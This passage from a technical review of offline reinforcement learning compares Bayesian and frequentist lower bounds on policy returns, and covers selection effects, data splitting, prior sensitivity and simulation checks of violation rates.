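Petrik and Russell made a similar comparison with simulated data. In their simplest experiment, one action leads to five possible states with known values of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. They drew the true transition probabilities from a uniform Dirichlet prior, simulated 200 datasets of each size, and computed 95% bounds with 1,000 posterior draws. The credible ball gave tighter bounds than the Hoeffding confidence regions, and RSVF's were tighter still.

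The bounds from the credible ball and the confidence regions exceeded the true value in 0% of datasets, so they could have been tighter and still met a 95% guarantee. RSVF's bound exceeded it in about 5%, the most that guarantee permits. With one transition and a known value function, RSVF needs no union bound and no worst case across several states, so its bound is the posterior quantile.

The credible ball had no violations because its bound lies much further below the posterior mean than the 5% quantile does. Suppose a log of 100 records contains each of the five states 20 times. Under the posterior, the average next-state value then has mean 3 and standard deviation 0.14, and the 5% quantile lies 1.64 standard deviations below the mean. The 95% credible ball has a radius of about 0.25, so its worst case moves about 0.127 of the probability from the best state to the worst. This lowers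 the average by 0.51, or 3.7 standard deviations. A bound that low would exceed the true average in roughly one dataset in 10,000.

Petrik and Russell also made the confidence regions smaller than the theory allows. They treated any transition missing from a dataset as impossible, an idea they took from earlier work on sparse transition probabilities. This did no visible harm in their experiments, but it isn't safe in general. In the three-outcome example, it would rule out the bad outcome and give a bound of 0.25. If the true probability of the bad outcome were 5%, the true return would be 0.19, and 40% of logs with 18 records would contain no bad outcome, so the bound would be too high twice as often as permitted. Since the confidence regions gave looser bounds even with this help, the Bayesian methods' advantage is probably larger than the experiment shows.

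A second version of the experiment used a more informative prior. The five states were stock levels, and the only unknown was the mean of a normally distributed demand. Each record therefore gives information about all five transition probabilities. The credible ball's advantage over the confidence regions was much larger than in the first version, and RSVF again gave the tightest bounds. The violation rates were almost the same as before.

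### Why the bounds loosen over many steps

RSVF's 5% violation rate did not hold in full decision processes. On RiverSwim, with a uniform prior and 100 simulated datasets, the credible balls were only slightly better than the confidence regions. RSVF was clearly better than both, but none of the three produced any violations. The result was the same for a model of a growing pest population, in which a manager decides whether to apply a treatment. An earlier workshop paper, *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (Russel and Petrik, 2018), reports that RSVF's advantage over the credible ball on this kind of problem is almost a factor of two.

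Russel and Petrik attribute the remaining conservatism to the union bound, the approximate way RSVF builds its sets, and rectangularity. A rough calculation for the population model shows that two of these are enough to explain why there were no violations.

1. At 90% confidence, the level in the figure for this experiment (the text gives 95% for all experiments), the union bound leaves 0.25% for each state-action pair.
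2. If the posterior is roughly normal, this means going 2.81 standard deviations below the mean in each state. A 90% bound on a single quantity needs only 1.28.
3. Suppose that just four independent states contribute equally to the uncertainty about the return. The rectangular worst case lowers all four by 2.81 standard deviations at once, a total of 11.2. But independent errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the sum is only twice that of one state.
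4. The bound therefore lies 5.6 standard deviations below the mean return, and would be too high about once in 100 million datasets.

RSVF's sets are balls, which adds to this because the worst case over a ball for the final value function can lie well below the required quantile.

A violation rate of 0% shows that a bound is loose but not how loose. If only a single state mattered, the union bound alone would make violations as rare as about one dataset in 400, and an experiment with 100 datasets would usually contain no violations. Petrik and Russell's other measure, the average distance between the computed bound and the best possible return, is more informative, but it can be large either because the bound is loose or because the method chose a poor policy.

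### Changing the shape of the sets

Behzadian and colleagues compared the computed bounds directly on five standard problems. They simulated 20 records for each state and action, except in cart-pole, where a cart must balance a pole. For cart-pole, they fitted a linear model to 100 episodes, used it to generate data, and grouped the possible situations into 200 states.

The table gives their results at 95% confidence for balls that limit the total change in the transition probabilities. Each figure is the distance between the computed bound and the best return under the posterior mean model, divided by the size of that return. A figure of 1 means that the guaranteed return is zero if the model's return is positive, or a loss twice the model's loss if its return is negative, as it is in machine replacement and population control.

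| Problem | States | Credible, equal weights | Credible, optimized weights | Frequentist, equal weights | Frequentist, optimized weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim | 6 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Machine replacement | 10 | 1.56 | 0.41 | 5.83 | 1.05 |
| Inventory | 30 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 1.05 | 0.99 |
| Population control | 50 | 5.24 | 1.84 | 5.66 | 5.55 |
| Cart-pole | 200 | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

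Optimizing the weights reduced the loss by a factor of 2.8 on average for the credible sets and 1.6 for the frequentist ones. On RiverSwim and machine replacement, a frequentist set with optimized weights gave a better bound than a credible set with equal weights. This agrees with the three-outcome example, where the shape of the set mattered more than whether it was Bayesian or frequentist.

The weights barely improved the frequentist sets in the population and cart-pole problems because there were too few records. With 20 records, the standard formula for a confidence region gives a radius of about 2.06 for 50 states and 3.8 for 200. Both exceed the largest possible distance of 2, so these regions exclude no models. If the policy had been fixed in advance, the pointwise ball would have had a radius of 0.83 for 50 states and 0.91 for 200, which is still large but rules out some models.

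For the same reason, lowering the confidence level barely raises the frequentist bound. For cart-pole with equal weights, the bound was 2.80 at 95% confidence and 2.81 at 50%.

The results for the credible sets look better than they should. Behzadian and colleagues drew only 20 models from the posterior to compute each radius, so their rule picks the largest of the 20 distances, and a new draw from the posterior has about a 5% chance of lying outside the ball. RiverSwim has 12 state-action pairs, so a 95% guarantee allows only a 0.42% chance of this for each pair. With 5% for each, the chance that all 12 true vectors lie inside their balls is about 56%. The bounds may still be safe in practice, since the worst case is so cautious, but the argument from credible regions doesn't establish 95%. The tables contain no violation rates that would show whether the bounds reach it.

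For the frequentist sets with optimized weights, Behzadian and colleagues used the same data to choose the weights and the radius, which the guarantee does not allow. They write that this "does compromise the percentile guarantees" in their experiments, but the context suggests that they meant "does not compromise".

### Better bounds and better policies

Lobo and colleagues used each method to choose a policy, then calculated the 5% posterior quantile of that policy's return from separate posterior draws. Their table therefore compares the policies and doesn't show how far apart the methods' own bounds would be.

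| Method | RiverSwim | Inventory | Population control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior-quantile operator | 68.5 | 458.0 | −4,577 |
| The same, with a normal posterior | 67.3 | 452.8 | −4,570 |
| Credible ball, equal weights | 67.3 | 369.7 | −6,013 |
| Credible ball, optimized weights | 67.9 | 454.1 | −5,408 |
| Soft-robust | 61.8 | 460.6 | −6,933 |
| Hoeffding confidence region | 51.5 | 0.0 | −9,127 |

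On RiverSwim, the different Bayesian sets made almost no difference. Four of the methods that Lobo and colleagues tried, including two not shown here, scored exactly 67.27, which suggests they found the same policy. A tighter bound improves the policy only if it changes which action looks best, as it did on the inventory problem. The confidence region's policy earned nothing there, presumably because the worst case made any purchase of stock look like a loss. Optimizing the credible ball's weights closed nearly all of its gap to the posterior-quantile operator on the inventory problem, and slightly less than half of the gap in population control.

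The soft-robust method, which gives more weight to average performance and has no probabilistic guarantee, was slightly better than the posterior-quantile operator on the inventory problem. When Lobo and colleagues raised δ to 30%, the soft-robust method was better on every problem. On RiverSwim, the 30% posterior quantile of the return was 165 for its policy and 100 for the operator's. They suggest that giving more weight to average performance works well when the required robustness is low. The operator probably also did worse because it still takes a separate worst case in every state, which approximates the 30% quantile of the whole return poorly.

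A method without a guarantee can be a good source of policies if the analyst then computes the posterior quantile of the chosen policy's return.

The margins of error that Lobo and colleagues give come from ten runs that used overlapping samples of posterior draws, all based on one log per problem. They measure simulation noise, not how the results would vary from one log to another. On RiverSwim, the operator's margin of ±5.1 is larger than its lead over the credible balls. Each run on RiverSwim and inventory used only 80 draws. With 30 states, the operator's level is 0.17%, which is too small to resolve with 80 draws.

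### Where the logs are thin

All these logs came from simulators, and the largest problem had 200 states. The results don't show how well the methods would work on a real log in which an unrecorded cause, such as a mechanic's visits, affected the outcomes. They also don't show whether the ranking would hold in problems too large for a table of states, where the value function is an approximation. In Petrik and Russell's single-transition experiments, the true transition probabilities came from the same prior that the Bayesian methods used, so their prior was correct by design.

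The even spread of the data matters most when comparing Bayesian and frequentist bounds. Petrik and Russell gave every state the same number of records, and Behzadian and colleagues gave the same number to every state and action, except in cart-pole. Real logs often contain many records of common decisions and few or none of rare ones.

In the three-outcome example, the gap between the bounds widens as the number of records falls. With 18 records, the posterior quantile is 0.153 and the exact binomial bound is 0.143, a gap of 0.01. With only two records, one of each good outcome, they are −0.16 and −0.44. With no records, the frequentist bound is −1, the worst possible return, while the uniform prior alone still gives −0.44, so the gap of 0.56 comes entirely from the prior.

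## Bounds for a policy chosen with the same data

In offline reinforcement learning, an algorithm usually searches a log for a good policy, and the analyst then uses the same log to compute a lower bound for that policy. The pointwise radius √(2 ln(S/δ)/n) does not account for this reuse, for two reasons.

When the same data are used to choose a policy and bound its return, the lower bound can be too high more often than its confidence level allows, partly because the chosen actions tend to have luckier records than average. Suppose a machine has 20 speed settings, the log covers ten days at each, and the true survival probability is 0.6 at every setting. For a setting picked in advance, the log shows nine or more survivals 4.6% of the time. The exact bound is then at least 2.20, above the true return of 2.17, but this is rare enough for a 95% guarantee. If the analyst instead picks the setting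 with the best record, the bound is too high in 61% of logs.

This problem alone can be fixed with a small increase in the radius. Requiring the condition of lemma B to hold for every action, not just the policy's own, replaces ln(S/δ) with ln(SA/δ). With 20 states, four actions, 100 records for each state and action, and δ = 0.05, the radius rises from 0.35 to 0.38.

The other reason, which is harder to deal with, is that Lemma B compares the two updates at the policy's true value function, and this function can vary from log to log if the policy does. In the earlier example of a state with 100 equally likely next states, suppose that in each next state the policy can switch a machine on and earn 1, or leave it off and earn nothing. A cautious rule switches the machine on only in states that appear in the log. With 100 records, about 63 states appear, so the policy's true return is about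 0.63 (ignoring discounting). But every record leads to a state where the machine is on, so the estimated return is 1. The pointwise ball has a radius of 0.24 and gives a bound of 0.88, which is too high in practically every log. For any single policy fixed in advance, the same ball gives a correct bound in at least 95% of logs.

### What a valid bound costs

The analyst can use a bound that holds simultaneously for every policy the search might select, or hold out some records from the search and compute the bound from those. The table compares the radii for 20 states, four actions, 100 records per state-action pair and δ = 0.05.

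| Method | Inside the logarithm | Records used for the bound | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy fixed in advance | S/δ | 100 | 0.35 |
| Confidence region for every state and action | SA(2^S − 2)/δ | 100 | 0.65 |
| Union over all deterministic policies | S·A^S/δ | 100 | 0.82 |
| Half the log held out | S/δ | 50 | 0.49 |
| Four fifths of the log held out | S/δ | 80 | 0.39 |

The confidence region covers all policies at once, so its guarantee holds however the policy is chosen, including by the cautious rule. The union over policies applies the pointwise guarantee to each of the 4²⁰ (about a trillion) deterministic policies, with an equal share of δ for each. Its radius is larger than the confidence region's because there are more policies than subsets of next states. With only two actions, the two radii would be almost the same.

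Choosing from a short list of candidates gives a much smaller radius. If somebody writes down k policies before seeing the log, the logarithm becomes ln(Sk/δ). Ten candidates give a radius of 0.41, and the list can grow to 400 before the radius reaches 0.49, the same as for the half-split.

Holding out data works because the search doesn't use the held-out records, so the chosen policy is fixed with respect to them. Its true value function is then a constant again, and lemma B applies. If the log consists of whole runs, the analyst should split it by run, since records from the same run are related.

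Splitting the data leaves fewer records for learning the policy, a loss the radius does not reflect. With half of the 100 records, the cautious rule switches the machine on in only about 40 states, so the true return falls from 0.63 to 0.40. The held-out half gives a bound of about 0.22 on that return. The confidence region uses all the records both to choose the policy and to bound its return. Despite its radius of 1.20, it gives a bound of 0.40 on the better policy.

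An analyst can also learn one policy from each half and evaluate it on the other half. If each evaluation uses δ/2, both bounds hold together with probability at least 95%, so the analyst may deploy whichever policy has the higher bound. Using δ/2 instead of δ raises the radius from 0.49 to 0.52 in the 20-state example. Retraining the chosen policy on the full log before deployment would produce a different policy, and neither bound would apply to it.

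### The leave-one-out argument

Agarwal, Kakade and Yang (2019), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*, avoid splitting the data when the policy is optimal for the estimated model. They assume a simulator that supplies the same number of independent draws for each state and action. Because the records from a state s affect both the estimated transition vector p̄ for s and the value function V̂ that the planner computes, they have to separate the two in their proof.

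1. In the estimated model, make s absorbing, so that a process that enters s stays there. Let it earn (1 − γ)u at every step, which makes the value of s exactly u. Leave the other states alone.
2. The optimal value function of this altered model uses no records from s. For a fixed u, it is therefore independent of p̄, and a concentration inequality for a fixed vector applies.
3. If u equals V̂(s), the altered model has the same optimal value function as the original estimated model.
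4. V̂(s) depends on the log, but it is a single number. Apply the inequality at every u on a fine grid. Moving u to the nearest grid point changes no value by more than the distance moved.

The union bound now covers a grid of numbers instead of all subsets of next states. The grid in the proof has 1/(1 − γ)² points, or 10,000 for γ = 0.99, which adds 9.2 to the logarithm. Covering every subset of 1,000 states would add 693.

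Agarwal and colleagues use this to show that planning in the estimated model finds a policy within ε of the best one from about SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) draws in total, up to logarithmic factors. Their theorem holds for ε up to 1/√(1 − γ), while the earlier analysis by Azar and colleagues required ε to be at most 1/√((1 − γ)S). With γ = 0.99 and 1,000 states, this raises the largest permitted error from 0.32 to 10, on returns of up to 100, and reduces the smallest sample the theory covers by a factor of 1,000. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* credits later work with covering the full range of accuracies, including for a variant that randomly perturbs the rewards. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Linearly-Parameterized MDPs with a Generative Model* (2021) adapts the argument to linear transition models.

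The theorem contains an unspecified constant and compares the policy with the best possible one, so it doesn't supply a number to report. But the same argument works for the optimal policy of a robust Markov decision process, using lemma A at its robust value function v̂. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, so that values lie between 0 and 10. A grid with a spacing of 0.01 has 1,000 points, and the radius becomes

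ψ = √( 2 ln( 1000·SA/δ ) / n ) = 0.53.

Rounding to the grid can make each robust update too high by 0.009, so the analyst subtracts 0.09 from the final bound. The radius is larger than with a half-split, but the analyst can use all the data to choose the policy. With 100 states, the radius would be 0.56, compared with 1.25 for the confidence region.

This bound covers only the policy that the robust planner returns, not the cautious rule, whose choices in the next states depend directly on the records from the first state. It also requires records from different states to be independent, so it would need further work for a log of continuous runs.

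### High-confidence policy improvement

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, present a method that relies on a held-out set. The user chooses a minimum acceptable return and a failure probability δ. The algorithm either proposes a policy or reports that it found none, and the probability that it proposes one whose return is below the minimum is at most δ. They warn that testing even two policies on all the data can double the error rate.

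The algorithm puts one fifth of the runs into a training set and uses them to pick a single candidate policy. For each policy it considers, it predicts from the training runs what the lower bound would be on a test set as large as the other four fifths. It searches for the policy with the highest predicted return among those whose predicted bound reaches the required minimum. It then computes a lower bound for that candidate by importance sampling on the other four fifths, and proposes the policy only if this bound also reaches the minimum.

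With few training runs, this search tends to find candidates that look excellent and then fail. Thomas and colleagues therefore mix each candidate with the existing policy and choose the mixture by cross-validation within the training set. On Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must climb a hill, this reduced the number of runs needed to improve the policy from 900 to 400 when the bound came from a concentration inequality. A bootstrap bound needed as few as 50 runs when the method was applied repeatedly, but its guarantee is only approximate.

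The repeated version, Daedalus, deploys policies that pass, collects more runs and tests again. Each test has an error probability of at most δ, but the probability of at least one error grows with the number of tests. The original paper bounds this probability by 2δ for any number of tests. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the bound to kδ for k tests. At δ = 0.05, the bound reaches 100% after 20 tests, so a guarantee for the whole series needs a smaller δ for each test.

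Daedalus discards old test data, but a second version, Daedalus2, keeps it. This biases the tests, because some of the same runs both shape a candidate and test it. Earlier test results influence which policies collect new data, and so which candidates appear later. Thomas and colleagues still recommend Daedalus2, because they expect the larger test sets to matter more than the bias. They observed no errors in a grid world or a digital marketing problem, and error rates below 0.6% on Mountain Car, where 5% was allowed. The marketing result comes from only ten trials, though, and is compatible with an error rate of up to 26% per trial.

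A team whose candidate fails a test may want to try another on the same held-out data. Dividing δ by the number of permitted tests is enough to allow this if the team learns only whether each candidate passed and stops at the first pass. The team then reaches a tenth candidate only after nine failures, so the training data determine the whole list of candidates. In the 20-state example with 80 test records per pair, allowing ten tests raises the radius from 0.39 to 0.46. If the team sees the computed bounds, its next candidate can depend on the test data in many more ways, and this argument fails.

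### Why a Bayesian pays nothing

A Bayesian guarantee holds the log fixed, so any rule for choosing a policy from that log gives one particular policy π̂. The posterior δ-quantile of π̂'s return is a safe lower bound, just as it would be if π̂ had been named beforehand. The analyst doesn't have to hold out data or count the policies the search considered.

For the same reason, each ambiguity set can have failure probability δ/S instead of the δ/(SA) that Petrik and Russell use. The proof for the posterior-quantile operator also applies to ambiguity sets, because lemma A requires only one condition per state, for the action that π̂ takes there.

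The sets for the other actions influenced the choice of π̂, but the proof doesn't require them to be safe. A frequentist can't drop them, because π̂ varies from one log to another. For a roughly normal posterior with 20 states and four actions, dropping them moves each quantile from 3.23 to 2.81 standard deviations below the mean. With 100 actions, it would move from 4.06 to 2.81, so the reduction grows with the number of actions.

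The argument holds if the choice depends only on the log and on things unrelated to the true model, such as a coin toss. It fails if the choice depends on evidence about the model that the posterior leaves out. If a manager picks among the policies after watching an unrecorded trial, the analyst has to add that trial to the log and recompute the posterior.

### When the prior flatters a policy

This immunity depends on the prior, and optimization tends to select policies for which the prior is too favorable. Suppose the analyst relies on the manufacturer's claims and uses a Dirichlet(19, 1) prior, with mean 0.95, for the survival probability at each setting. The log contains 100 days at full speed, with 80 survivals, and no days at a new setting. The 5% posterior quantile of the return is 3.21 for full speed and 4.32 for the new setting, so the optimizer chooses the setting with no data.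 If the true survival probability there is 0.6, the return is 2.17, about half the bound.

The same prior inflates the bound much less for a full-speed policy fixed in advance. Replacing it with a uniform prior lowers that policy's bound from 3.21 to 2.88, compared with a drop from 4.32 to 1.05 for the new setting.

A prior that is vague about each setting can still be optimistic, because it can imply that at least one setting is almost certainly good. In the example with 20 settings, independent uniform priors give a bound of 2.34 after nine survivals in ten days, whether the analyst picked the setting in advance or because it had the best record. If the true survival probability is 0.6 for every setting, this bound fails for the best-looking setting in 61% of logs, as the frequentist bound did. This does not contradict the Bayesian guarantee, because such a case is almost impossible under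 the prior. The probability that 20 independent uniform numbers are all 0.6 or less is about one in 27,000.

The statistician Philip Dawid identified this problem in *Selection Paradoxes of Bayesian Inference* (1994). *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s* (Senn, 2008) quotes his observation that the posterior already takes all the data into account, so it doesn't matter whether someone chose a quantity before or after seeing them. Dawid saw nothing illogical in this, but he criticized the convenient standard priors, which he said typically have "an unreasonable determinism property". In a comment below *Dawid’s Selection Paradox* (Senn, 2013), he added that selecting by optimization can make the conclusions enormously more sensitive to the prior.

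Senn's explanation is that a fully specified prior for independent treatments amounts to knowing the whole population they come from, so the results of nine other treatments add nothing to it. He simulated groups of ten treatments and compared one picked at random with the one with the best observed result. For a given observed result, the expected true effect was the same in both cases, with estimated slopes of 0.19 and 0.20 against a theoretical value of 0.2.

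If the prior links the treatments through an unknown group average, the other treatments' results affect the estimate for the best one. In another of Senn's examples, the best treatment has an observed mean of 3 and the others average 1. Under the independent prior, the posterior mean for the best treatment is 2, however many others there are. If the prior assumes that all treatments have the same true effect, the estimate with 100 treatments is about 1. Intermediate priors can leave the estimate at 2 or even raise it slightly. Selection still needs no separate correction, because the posterior already takes the other results into account.

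For the 20 speed settings, suppose the log has 120 survivals in 200 days. A prior under which all settings share one unknown survival probability gives a bound of 1.95, below the true 2.17. With a hierarchical prior, the log can help determine how similar the settings are, but with few settings or short records, the answer still depends heavily on the prior. Senn points out that the degree of similarity is irrelevant for a single treatment but important once there are two.

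Later authors disagree about when a Bayesian should adjust for selection, partly because they consider different kinds of repetition. Yekutieli (2008), in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, treats selection as a problem of truncated data and argues that an adjustment is necessary if the prior is non-informative or the parameter is a fixed unknown constant. Suppose a supplier sends the analyst a ten-day log only if it shows at least nine survivals, and the log shows exactly nine. If the supplier tests a new machine each time, with survival probabilities drawn from the uniform prior, the usual bound of 2.34 is correct. If the supplier keeps retesting the same machine and withholds the logs that fail, the analyst has to divide the likelihood by the probability of passing. This lowers the bound to 1.04, because even a poor machine passes eventually.

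Harville (2022), in *Bayesian Inference Is Unaffected by Selection*, also questions the conventional view that no adjustment is needed when the analyst sees data only if they fall in a known set. An analyst with the complete log, including the records of rejected actions, doesn't face this truncation. Rasines and Young (2020), in *Bayesian selective inference*, argue that a posterior for a selected quantity generally needs an adjustment to be even approximately valid in the frequentist sense, over repeated samples.

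## Checking whether the guarantee holds

Nobody can tell from a real log whether a lower bound exceeds the policy's true return, because that return is unknown. In a simulation, the analyst picks the transition probabilities and can calculate the true return exactly. Running a method on many simulated logs therefore shows how often its bound exceeds the true return.

### Counting violations

1. Write down a complete transition model.
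2. Simulate a log from it, with the same size and the same logging policy as the real log, so that states with few real records also have few simulated ones.
3. Run the whole method on this log, including any policy search. Compare the bound with the true return of the resulting policy, and record any overshoot and its size.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times with the same model to get its violation rate.
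5. Draw many models from the prior, simulate one log from each, and count again.
6. Look for unfavorable models and repeat step 4 for each of them.
7. Repeat the exercise with other priors.

Step 4 tests the frequentist guarantee at one model. Step 5 tests the average over the prior, which should be at most δ under either guarantee. The same violation rate means different things in the two tests. For a nominal 5%:

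| Violation rate | One fixed model | Models drawn from the method's own prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | The bound is valid here but could be higher | The bound is safe on average but could be higher |
| 5% | The bound is as high as a 5% guarantee allows here | The result to expect from an exact posterior quantile |
| 20% | The method has no frequentist guarantee, but may still have a Bayesian one | The method has neither guarantee as implemented; look for a coding error or too few posterior draws |

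These readings require enough simulations. If the true violation rate is 5%, a test with 100 logs produces ten or more violations about 3% of the time, but 20 or more only about once in ten million tests. If 100 logs produce no violations, the analyst can rule out only rates above 3% at 95% confidence. Measuring a rate near 5% to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 logs.

Step 5 cannot reveal a bad prior, because it generates the true models from that prior. Lobo and colleagues' experiments cannot reveal one either, because they score policies on fresh draws from the posterior for a single log, and a wrong prior distorts those draws as much as the ones used for training. Steps 6 and 7 are meant to detect a bad prior.

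### A prior that is too optimistic

The three-outcome example shows what steps 6 and 7 can find. Two good outcomes each return 0.25, a bad one returns −1, the log has 18 records, and δ is 20%. Suppose the analyst's prior for the probability u of the bad outcome is Beta(1, 40), which has a mean of 0.024 and counts as much as one bad record and 40 good ones. Suppose also that the true u is 0.04, which makes the true return 0.20.

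1. If the log contains no bad outcomes, the posterior is Beta(1, 58). Its 80% quantile is 1 − 0.2^(1/58) = 0.027, so the bound is 0.216, which is too high.
2. If the log contains one bad outcome, the posterior is Beta(2, 57). Its 80% quantile is 0.051, and the bound of 0.187 is valid. More bad outcomes lower it further.
3. The bound therefore fails exactly when the log contains no bad outcomes, which has probability 0.96^18, or 48%.

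A binomial calculation confirms this without quantiles. After k bad outcomes, the posterior probability that u exceeds 0.04 equals the probability of at most k successes in 58 trials, each with success probability 0.04. This probability is 9% for k = 0 and 32% for k = 1. The bound is too high whenever the probability is below 20%, so only k = 0 produces a violation.

Averaged over the prior, the violation rate is still exactly 20%. Under the prior, u has a 67% chance of being below 0.027, where the bound never fails. In the remaining 33% of models, the bound fails 61% of the time on average. A true value of 0.04 is plausible under this prior, since u has a 20% chance of being even higher.

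The next table gives violation rates at a nominal rate of 20% for several true values of u. The uniform prior covers all three outcomes, as in the earlier comparison.

| True u | True return | Beta(1, 40) prior | Uniform prior | Exact binomial bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.225 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.04 | 0.200 | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.08 | 0.150 | 83% | 22% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 0.125 | 90% | 15% | 15% |
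| 0.97 | −0.963 | 100% | 100% | 10% |

The exact binomial bound fails less than 20% of the time in every row, as its guarantee requires. The uniform prior's bound is too high in every log when u is 0.97, a case to which the prior assigns very low probability. But after 18 bad outcomes in 18 records, it is only 0.014 too high. With the Beta(1, 40) prior and u = 0.10, the bound from a log without bad outcomes is 0.09 too high. Step 3 records the size of each overshoot because the sizes can differ this much.

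The violation rate can also jump between nearby models. With the Beta(1, 40) prior, it is 0% at u = 0.027 and 60% at u = 0.028. A test at one or two models can easily miss the region where the guarantee fails, so the analyst should try a fine grid of values, especially those at which a bad outcome is rare enough to be missing from many logs. Even a fine grid cannot prove that the guarantee holds for every model, which requires a mathematical argument.

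A small change in the prior can cause a similar jump in the failure rate. At u = 0.04, the bound never fails with a Beta(1, 21) prior but fails in 48% of logs with a Beta(1, 22) prior. An analyst who holds the wrong prior would struggle to detect the error from the data, because a log without bad outcomes has a probability of 69% under the Beta(1, 40) prior and 48% if u is 0.04.

A wrong prior may do less harm to the policy than to the bound. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) reports experiments with a Bayesian method whose prior means and covariances contain deliberate errors. The learned policy earned less reward as the errors grew, but still did better than the strongest competing method. Errors in the means mattered more than errors in the covariances. The experiments measured reward, so they don't show how often a lower bound would have failed.

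### When posterior quantiles have frequentist coverage

With enough data, the influence of the prior fades. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem gives conditions under which the posterior approaches a normal distribution around the maximum likelihood estimate. For transition probabilities, this estimate is the observed share of each next state. The posterior's spread also approaches the spread of the estimate over repeated logs, and a posterior quantile then has approximately the right violation rate:

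1. Over repeated logs, the estimated return is roughly normal around the true return, with some standard deviation s.
2. Given one log, the posterior for the return is roughly normal around the estimated return, with the same standard deviation s.
3. The 5% posterior quantile therefore lies 1.64s below the estimated return.
4. It exceeds the true return only if the estimate is more than 1.64s too high, which happens in about 5% of logs.

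(Lobo and colleagues write the theorem with the posterior centered on the true parameters. If that were right, the 5% quantile would always lie below the true return and the violation rate would be 0%.)

The failure rate can approach its nominal value slowly as the log grows. With the Beta(1, 40) prior and u = 0.04, the nominal 20% bound fails in 48% of logs with 18 records, 27% with 180, 24% with 1,000 and 22% with 10,000. The number of bad outcomes matters more than the number of records, and a log of 180 records contains only about seven bad outcomes. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) warns that credible and confidence sets can differ in finite samples, particularly when the prior is informative or the model is wrong.

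Lobo and colleagues assume for their large-sample results that every state and action appears in the log infinitely often. *Convergence Rates of Posterior Distributions in Markov Decision Process* (2019) states that the transition probabilities can be learned fully only if every state is visited infinitely often. If an action never appears in the log, its prior stays the same however many other records there are.

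Having many states can make the bound fail even when every state has records. Suppose an analyst has 100 records and uses a uniform Dirichlet prior over 20 possible next states. The prior counts as 20 more records. If the process can reach only two of the next states, the posterior still gives the other 18 a combined probability of 15% on average. If those 18 states are worth 1 and the two reachable ones are worth 0, the true average is 0 but its 5% posterior quantile is about 0.10, so the bound fails in every log.

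When a prior allows an unlimited number of categories, its credible intervals for a probability may not reach their nominal coverage, even in the limit of infinite data. *The Bernstein-von Mises theorem for the Pitman-Yor process of nonnegative type* (2021) studies one family of such priors, where the problem comes from a bias, and corrects it by shifting the intervals.

Logs of continuous runs need versions of the theorem for dependent data. *Stochastic Optimal Control with Side Information and Bayesian Learning* (2026) cites versions for Markov chains that cover only one unknown parameter, and assumes the result it needs for several parameters. *Bernstein-von Mises for Adaptively Collected Data* (2025) covers data whose collection depends on earlier outcomes. In one of its simulations, 95% credible intervals for a parameter called the margin had the right coverage except when the true margin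 was close to zero. Near zero, coverage was too high for some values and too low for others, even though the theorem applied. The paper suggests that these errors cancel when coverage is averaged over this region.

For a single unknown probability, a suitable prior gives a frequentist guarantee at every sample size. *Near-optimal Bayesian Solution For Unknown Discrete Markov Decision Process* (2019) uses a Beta quantile that equals the exact binomial limit. In both the machine example and the three-outcome example, using this quantile amounts to adding one imaginary bad record to the log.

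### Should safety depend on a prior?

A reviewer of Petrik and Russell's NeurIPS 2019 paper objected that any Bayesian approach to safety is only as good as its prior. The reviewer thought safety guarantees were mainly useful if they hold for any decision process, whatever the user knows about it, as bounds from concentration inequalities do. The reviewer added that anyone who has an accurate prior and can sample from the posterior could instead look for the Bayes-optimal policy, which has the highest average return over the posterior and can be found without a robust method. The reviewer was satisfied with Petrik and Russell's response and recommended acceptance.

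The argument for the Bayes-optimal policy assumes that only the average matters. With the uniform prior and the log of 18 good outcomes, the new policy's return has a posterior mean of 0.19, a 5% quantile of 0.08, and a 19% chance of being below 0.15. If the current policy reliably returns 0.15, maximizing the average means switching. But if a company installed the new policy at 1,000 sites, good and bad luck at individual sites would mostly cancel out, while an error in the transition model would affect all of them. A company that dislikes this kind of risk has a reason to look at the lower quantile.

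It would be coherent for such a company to put its dislike of risk into a utility function and maximize the average utility instead, but it would first have to agree on the function. The quantile also helps the company decide whether to collect more data, which the average does not settle. A log 100 times as long could give the same average of 0.19 with a 5% quantile of 0.18, and the case for waiting for more data would then be much weaker. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes interval estimates of a policy's value as a natural deployment gate because they show how uncertain the estimate is as well as how good the policy might be.

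The reviewer's concern about the accuracy of the prior remains, and it is more serious for a low quantile than for an average. In this example, replacing the uniform prior with Beta(1, 40) raises the average return from 0.19 to 0.23 and the 5% quantile from 0.08 to 0.19. An analyst can reduce dependence on the prior by computing the bound under several priors that informed people might hold and recommending deployment only if the lowest bound is good enough, but that bound will still be too optimistic if all of those priors are.

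### Bootstraps and ensembles

Sampling from an exact posterior is often impractical in large systems. One substitute is the bootstrap, which measures how much an estimate varies across artificial logs. In the model-based version, the analyst estimates the transition probabilities, simulates many new logs from those estimates, and computes the policy's return from each log. An older version resamples whole episodes from the real log.

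*Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the two in Cliff-walking, a grid in which falling off a cliff gives a reward of −50 and every other move gives −1. The logs came from a different policy than the one being evaluated. The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true return, with their average width in brackets.

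| Episodes in the log | Model-based bootstrap | Resampled episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 72% (687) | 93% (944) |
| 100 | 86% (96) | 99% (67) |
| 200 | 88% (5.6) | 94% (5.6) |
| 500 | 95% (3.5) | 93% (3.5) |
| 1,000 | 94% (2.5) | 94% (2.5) |

Each figure comes from only 100 simulated logs, so the 72% has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points. The intervals are also two-sided, and a miss violates the lower bound only when the whole interval lies above the true return. The published tables don't separate these misses from those in which the interval lies below it. With 50 episodes, the intervals are so wide on average that neither method gives a useful bound.

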